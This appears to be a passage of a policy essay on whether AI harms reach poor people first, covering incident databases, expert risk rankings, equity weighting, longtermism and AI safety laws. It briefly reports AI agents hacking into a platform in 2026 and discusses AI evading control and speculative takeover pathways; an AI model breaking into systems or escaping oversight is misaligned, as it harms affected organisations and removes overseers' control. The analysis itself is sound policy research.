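The study concerns emergency aid in the age of network television, and sending aid is a much easier decision than regulating an industry. It also can't separate the effect of a country's poverty from that of its distance or its political importance to Americans. But it gives good reason to doubt that the worst early AI harms would receive the most attention. If an AI-run payment system failed in Malawi the same week a famous company released a new model, most foreign newsrooms would probably cover the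 model rather than the failure.

### When harm to poor people brought quick reform

Harm to poor people sometimes brings rapid change. On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within about three weeks, large European clothing companies had signed a binding agreement on independent safety inspections of their suppliers' factories.

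The Rana Plaza collapse was sudden, the pictures were terrible, and shoppers in rich countries recognised the labels in the rubble. Earlier signs of danger had prompted much less action. Five months before, a fire at another Bangladeshi clothing factory had killed more than 100 people. The day before the collapse, cracks appeared in Rana Plaza. A bank in the building told its staff to stay away, but managers ordered the garment workers back in.

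The response to a grading algorithm was even quicker. When the pandemic forced England to cancel school exams in 2020, the exam regulator used a statistical model to adjust the grades teachers had proposed. The model lowered almost 40% of them and tended to favour private schools, whose small classes often kept their teachers' grades. Pupils received their results on 13 August, and the government dropped the model on 17 August after protests.

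Those pupils had advantages that Robodebt's victims lacked. They all got their grades on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers had expected. Many also had well-off parents, and universities were about to allocate places. Robodebt letters arrived at different times, and recipients might well have thought the mistake was their own.

Officials also responded fairly quickly after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. California sued OpenAI in November, the *Los Angeles Times* reported, and by early December the European Commission was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reuters.

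Governments may have acted faster partly because the victims were prominent companies, but there were other reasons. Computer records showed what the agents had done, the companies disclosed it, and many officials were already worried about AI systems getting out of control. A lawsuit or an investigation is also only a first step, and Australia's Ombudsman took that step on Robodebt within months of the public outcry.

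### What incident databases leave out

The AI Incident Database, the best-known public database of AI incidents, is of little use for finding out whether poor people are already hurt more often, because it counts events rather than victims. It collects news stories and other reports and groups them by event. It lists MiDAS as a single incident with 14 reports, including the Detroit Free Press's *Michigan residents falsely accused of jobless fraud can sue, Supreme Court says* (2019). An incident that harmed only one person would also be listed as a single incident.

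The database's basic entry briefly identifies the people harmed but has no field for their income. Researchers have classified some incidents in more detail, recording the country and whether the harm fell unequally on people of different financial means. The OECD's incident monitor records the country and broad groups such as workers or consumers, but not how poor the people harmed were. It draws its incidents from English-language news.

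These gaps can make the less harmed group look like the more harmed one. Suppose AI systems harm 100 people in a poor district and 50 in a rich one. If journalists report 10% of the cases in the poor district and 60% of those in the rich one, a database of reported cases will contain 10 poor victims and 30 rich ones. Anyone who relied on it would conclude that the rich district had three times as many victims as the poor one, when it had half as many.

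Other harms are missing from incident counts because nobody recognizes that AI was involved. A woman turned down for a job may never learn that a program rejected her application. A farmer who loses money to a scam that uses a cloned voice may think the voice was real. Counts of reported incidents are therefore weak evidence about whom AI harms first.

### When would early harm work as a warning?

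Early harm is most likely to prompt action when it strikes many people at once and they can see that the same thing harmed them all. Poor victims are much more likely to get a response if a union, a newspaper or a legal aid office takes up their case. An AI-enabled attack that cut off a large city's water would meet most of these conditions even if the city was poor. Wrongful decisions by a welfare system would meet few of them, and a slow decline in hiring would meet fewer still.

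A pandemic would be impossible to miss, but investigators might never establish that AI had helped cause it. Even when AI's part is clear, people may draw a different lesson from the one safety researchers hope for. *Will there be warning shots?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical case in which a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon, and AI companies respond by arguing that they must move faster to build better defences.

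The benefit scandals led to reforms, but mostly of benefit systems. Michigan banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies flagged by a computer, and the Dutch stopped reclaiming a full year's allowance over small errors. People took the scandals mainly as lessons about how governments treat claimants, and few saw them as a reason to limit more powerful AI.

Delay may matter more with AI than with these older systems, because AI systems improve quickly. Robodebt's rule stayed equally crude throughout, so the danger did not grow much while officials ignored the complaints. Almost five years passed between the first legal warning about Robodebt and the end of averaging. A delay of that length ending in December 2026 would have begun before ChatGPT existed.

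## Should unequal harm change which AI risks are tackled first?

Officials who can't rely on early harm as a warning have to decide in advance which AI risks deserve most of their money and attention. Rankings usually combine a harm's likelihood and size, but considering who would bear the harm can change the order.

### How experts rank AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) had 272 experts from 37 countries rate 24 AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, before the incidents of 2026.

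For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points of probability among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the top level of some other kind of harm, such as a global collapse of democracy. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, experts had to use the highest level that applied if an outcome involved several kinds of harm.

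These five risks had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 with current practices | Chance with cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power and benefits | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
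| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

The scores are so close that the order of these five means little. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under current practices. Five stayed above 10% even with precautions: three from the table, plus environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The percentages are averages of the experts' beliefs and may be too high, because people who worry about AI are probably more willing to take part in such a study.

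Experts also judged AI users and affected members of the public the most vulnerable to these risks, and gave most of the responsibility for dealing with them to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. Saeri and colleagues point out that this split weakens the incentive to act. A developer that delays a product to make it safer loses sales, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

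The experts rated the vulnerability of seven roles, such as developer or user, and 14 sectors of the economy, but nobody asked them about income. The "affected stakeholder" role includes both billionaires and street traders. Inequality appears only as one of the 24 risks, so experts could say that AI might increase it, but they could not rate whether cyberattacks, for example, would hurt poor people more than rich people.

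Sector categories can also hide harm to poor people. Charities and other civic groups shared a category with hotels and restaurants, and experts generally rated that category as less vulnerable than most. One expert objected that attacks on organisations that help vulnerable people can do unusual damage, citing a 2022 attack on the International Committee of the Red Cross that exposed data about more than 515,000 people, including some whom war or migration had separated from their families.

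Of the 211 experts whose region the study reports, 167 were from North America or Europe and two were from Africa. Their ranking might have been different if more of them had come from poor countries, though it is hard to guess how. Researchers could also ask the public. In 2024, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* surveyed 400 American voters and 120 experts about 18 risks.

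### Why money totals hide poor victims

The Delphi scale counts every death equally, but it measures lost livelihoods in dollars, so a poor worker's counts for less. One expert noted that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, the loss would reach the catastrophic level. It would take 50 million workers on $2,000 a year to lose as much. If five million workers on $2,000 lost a year's pay, the $10 billion loss would be only "severe", even though many of them might go hungry. An expert could count the hunger as physical harm, but might overlook it.

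The scale also sets a lower bar for catastrophic financial losses than for catastrophic death tolls. Putting $100 billion at the same level as a million deaths implies a value of $100,000 per death, while American transport regulators value preventing one death at more than $13 million. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm.

Disaster planners have faced a similar problem for much longer. *Unbreakable*, a World Bank report (Hallegatte, Vogt-Schilb and colleagues, 2017), describes two flood defences that cost the same. One would prevent $10 million of damage a year in a wealthy district, and the other $5 million in a poorer city. A planner who compares only the damage will choose the wealthy district, even if people in the poorer city would suffer more from their smaller loss.

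Hallegatte and colleagues estimated losses from floods, storms, earthquakes and tsunamis in 117 countries. They started with the damage to buildings and other assets, then estimated how much less people could consume, given their savings and the help they would receive. They converted the lost consumption into lost wellbeing by treating a dollar as worth more to a poor person than to a rich one.

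The poorest fifth of people in each country bore 11% of the asset losses but 47% of the wellbeing losses. These figures imply that each dollar lost by the poorest fifth reduced wellbeing about seven times as much as a dollar lost by everyone else. *Global Socio-economic Resilience to Natural Disasters* (Middelanis, Jafino and colleagues, 2025), a later World Bank study of 132 countries, estimated the shares at 9% and 33%, which implies a ratio of about five.

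The choice of measure can reverse a decision. Hallegatte and colleagues compared two worldwide programmes that would each reduce the number of people exposed to disasters by 5%:

| People protected | Asset losses avoided each year | Wellbeing gained each year, as the equivalent in national consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Only people in the poorest fifth | $7 billion | $40 billion |
| Only people in the other four-fifths | $19 billion | $22 billion |

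Protecting richer people prevents more damage, while protecting poorer people does more for wellbeing.

Savings, insurance and public support matter as well as income. A dollar of damage reduced wellbeing by the equivalent of four dollars in Guatemala but only about $1.23 in Denmark. Middelanis and colleagues found that people in low-income countries took 56% longer to recover than people in high-income ones. Richer countries were more resilient mainly because more of their people had formal jobs, bank accounts and social protection. This suggests governments could reduce some of the harm from AI without knowing what form it will take. For example, a system that gets payments to families quickly after a flood could also do so after a cyberattack.

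The 2017 report's estimates leave out deaths, injuries and political unrest, which could matter more than property damage in a severe AI disaster. They also assume that a dollar matters more to poor people, so the results depend on that assumption and are not evidence for it.

### How much more does a poor person's loss count?

Economists often assume that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so that losing a given percentage of income is equally bad for everyone. Under this assumption, losing $2,000 is worse for someone earning $10,000 a year, who loses a fifth of their income, than for someone earning $100,000, who loses a fiftieth.

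The loss of wellbeing is the logarithm of income before the theft minus the logarithm of income after it:

- For the poorer victim, ln(10,000) − ln(8,000) = 0.223.
- For the richer victim, ln(100,000) − ln(98,000) = 0.020.

The poorer victim loses about eleven times as much wellbeing as the richer one. The thief would have to take $20,000 from the richer victim to do the same harm.

Unequal harm can change which crime police should tackle first. Suppose one AI-run scam takes $2,000 from each of 1,000 people with incomes of $10,000, and another takes $2,000 from each of 5,000 people with incomes of $100,000. The second scam steals five times as much money, but the first does more than twice as much damage to wellbeing.

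An equity weight multiplies each person's loss by a number that is higher the poorer they are. A common formula divides a reference income by the person's income and raises the result to a power, η (eta). A higher η means the value of an extra dollar falls faster as people get richer.

| Value of η | How much more a dollar lost on $10,000 counts than a dollar lost on $100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 (no weighting) | The same |
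| 1 (logarithmic wellbeing) | 10 times |
| 1.3 (a value the British Treasury has suggested) | 20 times |
| 2 | 100 times |

The theft example gave eleven instead of ten because $2,000 is a large part of a $10,000 income, and each dollar lost hurts more than the one before.

These weights follow from counting everyone's wellbeing equally and assuming that extra money does more for people who have less. Under prioritarianism, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made prominent, even the same gain in wellbeing matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off.

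One version of prioritarianism takes the square root of each person's wellbeing and adds up the results. Raising someone's wellbeing from 16 to 25, a gain of nine points, then counts as much as raising a better-off person's from 64 to 81, a gain of 17, because each change adds one to the total.

#### Objections to weighting

Nobody knows the right value of η. Researchers infer it from tax systems, surveys and people's choices about risk, and they get different answers. An official with a favourite project could therefore choose a value that ranks it first. Using several values helps, because a ranking that stays the same whether η is 1 or 2 is more trustworthy than one that changes.

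The logarithmic formula also gives an infinite loss of wellbeing if a scam takes somebody's entire income, so that one victim outweighs any number of people who lose only part of theirs. Analysts avoid this by assuming that everyone has some minimum to live on, but the minimum they choose can affect the result.

Many economists would prefer to prevent the largest total loss and let taxes and benefits deal with inequality. If a project saves rich people $10 million and the alternative saves poor people $5 million, the government could choose the first and give the poor some of the gain. This works only if the government actually pays them, and it may be unable to tax people abroad who gain from AI.

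The philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve raised a further objection to prioritarianism in 2009. It concerns a patient who may develop either a mild or a severe disability and must choose a treatment before finding out which. If only this patient's interests are at stake, choosing the treatment with the best average result seems reasonable. A prioritarian doctor would give extra weight to the severe case, and so might choose a treatment that is worse for the patient on average. Even people who want to help the worst off may find that hard to accept.

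Weighting matters most for financial harms such as fraud, long power cuts and lost wages. It matters less for a pandemic, because a planner can count deaths and value every life equally.

### The case for putting extinction first

Some people think unequal harm should barely affect which AI risks are tackled first. Extinction would kill poor people too, so even someone who cares only about them has reason to prevent it.

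The argument for tackling extinction risk first can hold even if we count only people alive today. Suppose that one programme would reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and another would certainly prevent a million deaths among the world's poorest people. With about 8.3 billion people alive, the first programme would save about 8.3 million lives on average.

Counting future people makes the case for prioritizing risks to humanity's future much stronger. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill defend longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) quotes Ord's argument that risking humanity's future for a present advantage is "profoundly parochial and dangerously short-sighted", because nearly all the people whose interests are at stake are not yet born. MacAskill asks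 readers to imagine living through every human life, past and future, and consider what they would then want people to do today.

If the future could contain a trillion people, reducing the chance of extinction by even 0.01 percentage points would save 100 million lives on average, and no plausible equity weight would make the programme for the poor rank higher.

Jecker and colleagues reply that no one is wronged by never existing. Many philosophers share this intuition, but it does not affect the argument about people alive today.

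Uncertainty is a more serious problem for that argument. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament in which participants put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Even if correct, that estimate does not measure how much a particular law or research grant would lower the risk. Few people could say with confidence whether the first programme would reduce the chance of extinction by closer to 0.1 or 0.01 percentage points. At 0.01, it would save 830,000 present lives on average, and the programme for the poor would be the better choice.

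Jecker and colleagues also object that longtermism could justify sacrificing the rights of people alive now. They note that MacAskill concedes longtermism supports moving resources from the global poor to preventing extinction. A longtermist could respect rights and still move resources this way, so the concern about resources is harder to answer than the concern about rights.

These critics also complain that longtermism's main advocates are mostly white, male and Western, and that many get money from the technology industry. That is a good reason to check the advocates' assumptions, especially about what people elsewhere value, but it doesn't show that their conclusion is wrong.

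Adding up harms and benefits also misses an objection from fairness. If a company takes a risk with everyone's lives, its owners may become very rich if things go well, while a farmer in Malawi shares the danger and gets little of the profit. The farmer could reasonably complain even if the gamble had a good average result. This objection is compatible with putting extinction first, because both positions condemn companies that take such risks.

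Jecker and colleagues still want people to consider extinction, but together with present harms, other threats to humanity and AI's possible benefits. That is sensible, but it leaves open the hard question of how much attention each should get.

### Could early harm make a catastrophe likelier?

Even someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to prevent harm to poor people if that harm increases the risk of a larger disaster. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, a 2022 paper, argues that the harms of existing AI could make other threats to humanity worse. The paper describes itself as only a first step.

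Bales (2025) gives a more detailed version in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. A polycrisis is a set of harms that do more damage together than they would separately. Bales argues that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these will make each other worse, and that the combined result could be a catastrophe.

The second part matters most here. Bales describes four ways in which AI harms could leave a society less able to deal with others:

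- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which weakens the state.
- Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and public patience.
- Rich people can protect themselves from many harms, so those with the power to act notice less and have less reason to help.
- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

A weakened society might then hand most decisions to AI, let a few people seize control, or fail to stop a takeover it could otherwise have resisted. Bales calls these final steps speculative. He deliberately focuses on what could go wrong, and acknowledges that an early accident might instead lead to better regulation.

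The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls a similar process "accumulative" risk. Smaller disruptions gradually wear down a society's resilience until one more shock causes a collapse. She contrasts this with "decisive" risk, such as a sudden takeover by a very capable AI system. According to Bales, she uses ideas from systems analysis and illustrates them with an openly speculative story set in 2040.

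Neither argument is mainly about poor people. Poor people would be especially important if harm could spread from them to everyone else, and there is some evidence for three ways this might happen.

#### Weakly defended computers

In October 2016, attackers used large numbers of badly secured cameras and routers to overload Dyn, a company that helps direct internet traffic. Many people could not reach Twitter, Netflix and other sites for several hours. Mirai, the malware behind the attack, had infected many devices in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam.

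The attack shows that weak security in one place can disable much better-defended services elsewhere. An AI system that had escaped control might also use poorly secured devices such as internet cameras. But the services returned the same day, and people who own internet cameras are not usually among the poorest. A country's weak security can endanger other countries without causing obvious hardship at home.

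#### Uncontained outbreaks

Disease provides better evidence. The West African Ebola epidemic probably began in Guinea in December 2013, but health officials did not identify the virus until March 2014. By then it had spread, and it eventually killed more than 11,000 people, nearly all in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. When a traveller brought the virus to Nigeria, health workers stopped the outbreak there at 20 cases, partly by using staff and an emergency centre from the country's polio programme.

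Nigeria was not rich, so its success against Ebola suggests that good public health services matter more than national income. Ebola is also harder to catch than influenza, and wealthy countries had only a handful of cases. If an engineered virus spread through the air, a three-month delay could endanger everyone.

#### Unrest

The evidence on unrest is less direct. The economists Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Majlesi found that American congressional districts facing more competition from Chinese imports became more likely to elect strongly partisan politicians. Job losses can therefore change politics, but electing a different member of Congress is much less serious than the breakdown of a state.

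Unrest might not start with the poorest people either. Bales draws on work by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, in which inequality encourages more people to seek a place in the elite. Those who fail may try to overthrow it, with support from the wider public. On this account, a graduate who expected a good office job and can't find one may threaten stability more than someone who has always been poor. Young office workers seem to be among the first to lose opportunities to AI, so this part of the argument could apply even if the poor are not hit first.

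Two of Bales's other mechanisms also have some support. He points out that COVID-19 used up much of the British government's and health system's spare capacity. Officials who did not depend on benefits were slow to respond to the benefit scandals. But none of this evidence shows that a weakened society would lead to a permanent catastrophe. The evidence is a good reason to fund disease surveillance in poor countries, where the link is clearest, but not to treat every harm to poor people as a step towards extinction.

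### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Jecker and colleagues argue that dramatic warnings about extinction draw attention away from current harms, particularly to disadvantaged groups. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments, they showed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain different descriptions of AI's risks and then measured their concerns.

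Warnings about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which still concerned them more than extinction. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying about extinction makes them worry less about present problems.

A survey participant can worry about two things at once, but a minister with one bill to pass, or a foundation with a fixed budget, may have to choose. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore goes too far in concluding from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, similarly says that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, regulation and the choice of experts.

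*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a broader analysis from 2025, also found little support for the distraction claim. It reports that attention to immediate concerns had not fallen as talk of extinction spread, and in some cases had grown. Both could have risen because AI was in the news more often, so this doesn't show that one helped the other. It also doesn't show whether attention to present harms would have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

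Talking about present harms might even be a better way to interest people in AI policy. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that messages about extinction have not led to lasting public mobilisation, while people become more concerned when they hear about nearer threats such as job losses and damage to mental health. However, people worried about their jobs may not support the measures that would best prevent extinction.

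### Where the approaches agree and differ

People who rank risks by total losses, use equity weights or put extinction first could all support strict controls on AI that helps people make biological weapons, because a pandemic could cost trillions of dollars, do the most damage in poor countries and, at worst, threaten humanity. All three groups could also support improving disease surveillance where health services are weak and paying engineers to fix flaws in free software that both banks and village clinics use.

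Their priorities differ more when money or staff can go to only one place:

| Choice | Lowest total financial loss | Equity weights | Extinction first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to give extra cybersecurity staff | Large banks and companies | Clinics, benefit offices and small lenders | AI companies and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens |
| How to spend an AI safety budget | Preventing the costliest failures | Quick payments to people who lose income, and help with appeals | Research on controlling advanced AI |
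| Which early harms to investigate first | Those with the largest bills | Those that push people into destitution | Those that show AI systems evading control |

The choice is sometimes between benefits and harms to the same people, rather than between rich and poor. Delaying a powerful AI model might lower the risk of extinction, but it could also delay cheap medical advice for people who live far from a doctor. Someone using equity weights would have to compare the benefits of that advice with the harm the model might do to those same people. Someone who puts extinction first would usually favour the delay if it made the model safer, but not if a less careful developer would release a similar model first.

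## What do AI laws and safety policies do about who is harmed?

Most rules on severe AI risk define it by deaths or financial losses, regardless of who the victims are. A few rules name poor or vulnerable people, but these rules mainly concern smaller harms, such as manipulation and unfair decisions about benefits.

### How the rules define severe harm

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. All three laws rely on published safety plans and incident reports, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains. California's law, SB 53, puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, about five to eight companies according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

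| Rule | What counts as severe | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | Significant effects on the EU market from a model's reach, or from harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | Duties since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
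| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025 version) | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Still used to rate new models |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (definition from 2023) | Thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Rewritten in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally |

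New York has opened registration for developers, and its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois law starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Congress could still override all three laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state laws for three years, and a Senate draft from September would also override them.

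California's SB 53 counts deaths equally wherever they happen. Its definition of catastrophic risk, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, covers "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" and does not require the victims to be Californian or American. An incident that killed 51 people in Malawi would qualify if it involved a frontier model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

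The money threshold is less even-handed. An AI agent that stole $1.2 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange would exceed the $1 billion threshold, but one that stole $2,000 from each of 400,000 poor families would not, because the total is $800 million. California's economy produces $1 billion in about two hours, while Malawi's takes roughly a tenth of a year. Losing Malawi's entire annual output would still fall far short of OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars.

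Harm to poor people may also fail to qualify because it does not happen all at once. If thousands of separate AI-run scams each ruined a few families, no single incident would reach the threshold. Slow job losses would not count either, and wages that people never got to earn are probably not "property". OpenAI's framework has a similar gap, since it tracks only risks whose harms would be "instantaneous or irremediable".

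Lawmakers gave casualties more weight as they revised the state bills. An earlier draft of SB 53 required more than 100 casualties, according to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, and an earlier version of New York's bill required at least 100, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. Both states halved that number but kept the dollar threshold. A casualty now counts as much as about $20 million of damage, whereas the scale in the Delphi study implies $100,000 per death. New York also excludes falls in share prices from the damage, so a stock market loss can't make an incident count as a catastrophe.

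#### What incident reports leave out

Developers must report some incidents that fall well below these thresholds, such as a loss of control that injures one person. They have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Members of the public can report incidents too.

California and New York don't require incident reports to include who was hurt. The reports must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. They are exempt from public records laws, and officials will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Those totals may therefore be no better than existing incident databases at showing whether poor people are hurt more often.

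New York could collect victims' location and approximate income without a new law, because its new AI office can make rules that require more information after an incident. California must review its definitions of the models and developers its law covers every year, but the required review does not include the harm thresholds.

The EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they meet the AI Act's duties, is better on this point because companies that follow it are expected to identify the victim or affected group when they report a serious incident. They are also expected to assess four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk is broader than California's because it includes threats to fundamental rights, but it is tied to effects in the EU. A model that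 did most of its damage in Kenya would fit California's definition more easily.

### Rules that name vulnerable people

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system distorts their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It would cover, for example, a system that finds people in desperate financial trouble and pushes them into ruinous loans. The ban has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

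The ban covers AI that manipulates poor people, but not AI that rejects their benefit claims or takes their jobs, because neither changes how they behave. A criminal gang that uses AI to defraud pensioners is already breaking the law, and another fine is unlikely to deter it.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some organisations to assess an AI system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must list the groups it is likely to affect, the harms each group might suffer, and what they will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. It was due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it until December 2027.

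This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring an assessment of who would be hurt. It might have helped Dutch parents, since the tax office would have had to consider how its model affected foreign and low-income families. It would probably not have covered Robodebt or Michigan's MiDAS, even if they had been used in Europe, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules people wrote, and both systems did little more than that.

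Article 27's larger omission concerns severe risk. It does not apply to AI that runs critical infrastructure such as power and water, to most private employers, or to developers of general-purpose models. A company whose model could help someone black out a city will therefore not have to consider who would be without power longest, even though a council that uses AI to check housing benefit will have to consider poor tenants.

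### Cyber defence and vaccines

Governments could also reduce unequal harm directly, for example by subsidising cyber defence for small clinics and councils that could not otherwise afford it. In 2021 the United States set aside $1 billion over four years for state and local governments' cybersecurity, with a quarter reserved for rural areas. But in 2025 the federal government stopped funding a free service that had warned local governments of attacks for about two decades, and the organisation that ran it began to charge.

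AI companies can also give defenders their best models before attackers get them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, to several large technology companies and about 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The company offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software.

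Most of the chosen partners were already well defended. Their fixes to free software also protect village clinics, but only those that install the updates. Paying someone to install them for a thousand clinics might protect more poor people than giving each clinic a powerful model that nobody there has time to use.

Vaccines make people less susceptible to a disease, and stockpiling vaccines makes them available sooner. COVAX, an international scheme to share COVID-19 vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021. It did not ship its billionth dose until January 2022, largely because rich countries had bought most of the early supply and India, a major producer, had restricted exports.

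Agreements made before a pandemic may work better. Under a 2011 World Health Organization framework for influenza, manufacturers that receive virus samples promise to set aside part of their future vaccine production, and WHO has secured about a tenth of that production this way. The Pandemic Agreement adopted in 2025 goes further, because participating manufacturers would give WHO access to 20% of their vaccines, medicines and tests in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. But the agreement left the details to an annex that countries still had to negotiate. Neither promise has been tested in a severe pandemic, and a government might block exports again if its own citizens were dying.

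### Faster repairs and quicker payments

Utilities could reconnect vulnerable customers first, which improves coping capacity by shortening the time they have to manage without power. But this can increase the total time that households spend without power. In the earlier example of two damaged lines, starting with the 60 mobile homes would add 3,360 hours to that total.

It is often cheaper to help people where they are. British electricity network companies keep a register of customers who are elderly, ill or otherwise vulnerable, and offer them extra support in a power cut, though not necessarily an earlier reconnection. The American health department maps where Medicare patients rely on electrical medical equipment, so that rescuers can bring patients batteries or evacuate them. There is little direct evidence on how many lives these schemes save. The schemes also identify people mainly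 by age and health, so a healthy family that can't afford a hotel may not qualify.

There is better evidence for income support, at least when it arrives quickly. In July 2020, the World Food Programme sent about $53 to each of more than 23,000 households in Bangladesh when forecasts showed that a severe flood was coming. A later study found that families who received the money were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar families who did not. A government could also send money quickly when a cyberattack stops wages or benefits, provided the payment system still works.

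Help for people who lose their jobs has a poorer record. The United States created Trade Adjustment Assistance for workers displaced by imports. To qualify, workers had to show that trade had caused their job loss. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that for every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, this assistance rose by only about 23 cents per adult, while disability payments rose by about $8. A similar scheme for AI would be harder to run, because companies rarely disclose that a language model is the reason they didn't hire someone.

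### Taxing AI use

Wage taxes help fund income support, but they may raise less money as AI replaces workers. *Position* proposes a "token tax", a surcharge on the tokens (small pieces of text) that a model processes. At a 10% rate, the provider would pay the government 10 cents for every $1 of AI use it sold. No country has such a tax yet.

Its main attraction for poorer countries is that the government in the customer's country would collect it, not the government where the computers are. A user in Argentina would generate revenue for Argentina even if the model ran in Virginia. Cloud companies would check the number of tokens. If they couldn't verify the count, they would charge based on average use for that type of model. If that also failed, auditors would examine the model itself. The paper acknowledges that reliable versions of the first two checks don't exist yet.

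However, the proposal does not solve the problem of lost export industries. When an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila with AI, the tokens are used in the United States, so the Philippines collects no tax on them. The hypothetical exporting country described earlier lost $700 million a year in wage taxes. If its residents spent $300 million a year on taxable AI services, a 10% token tax would raise $30 million, or about 4% of the loss.

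The tax would also exempt AI that one business sells to another, to avoid discouraging investment. Consumption taxes normally include this exemption, but it means an insurer that replaced its clerks with AI might pay no token tax. The tax could then raise money from AI without doing much to slow the replacement of workers.

*Position* considers several other objections:

- AI companies might move or invest less. Exempting small firms and starting the tax only once AI profits are very large would reduce this risk.
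- Companies could avoid the tax by running open models on their own computers, which would be hard to monitor.
- Providers might raise prices, so people who can only just afford AI would lose access. Some languages also need more tokens for the same sentence, so different languages might need different rates.
- The United States or China might retaliate. The American government has threatened tariffs against countries that tax digital services.

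The threat of retaliation is realistic. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, hours before the first payments were due, after the United States broke off trade talks. If Canada could not resist that pressure, Malawi probably could not either. The paper suggests that countries act in groups, as EU members do. This would help poor countries most if they could join a group that includes large markets.

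### Making companies pay

Liability gives victims more of a voice and companies a reason to prevent harm. The best current test is California's lawsuit over the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents. It alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's experiments. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

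Poor people benefit when a government sues, because they don't need to find a lawyer. They have less to gain from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Only officials can enforce it, and penalties are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are small sums for companies with revenue above $500 million. The act creates no right for victims to sue, though it leaves their rights under other laws intact. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a draft U.S. Senate bill would go further and give AI companies a duty of care.

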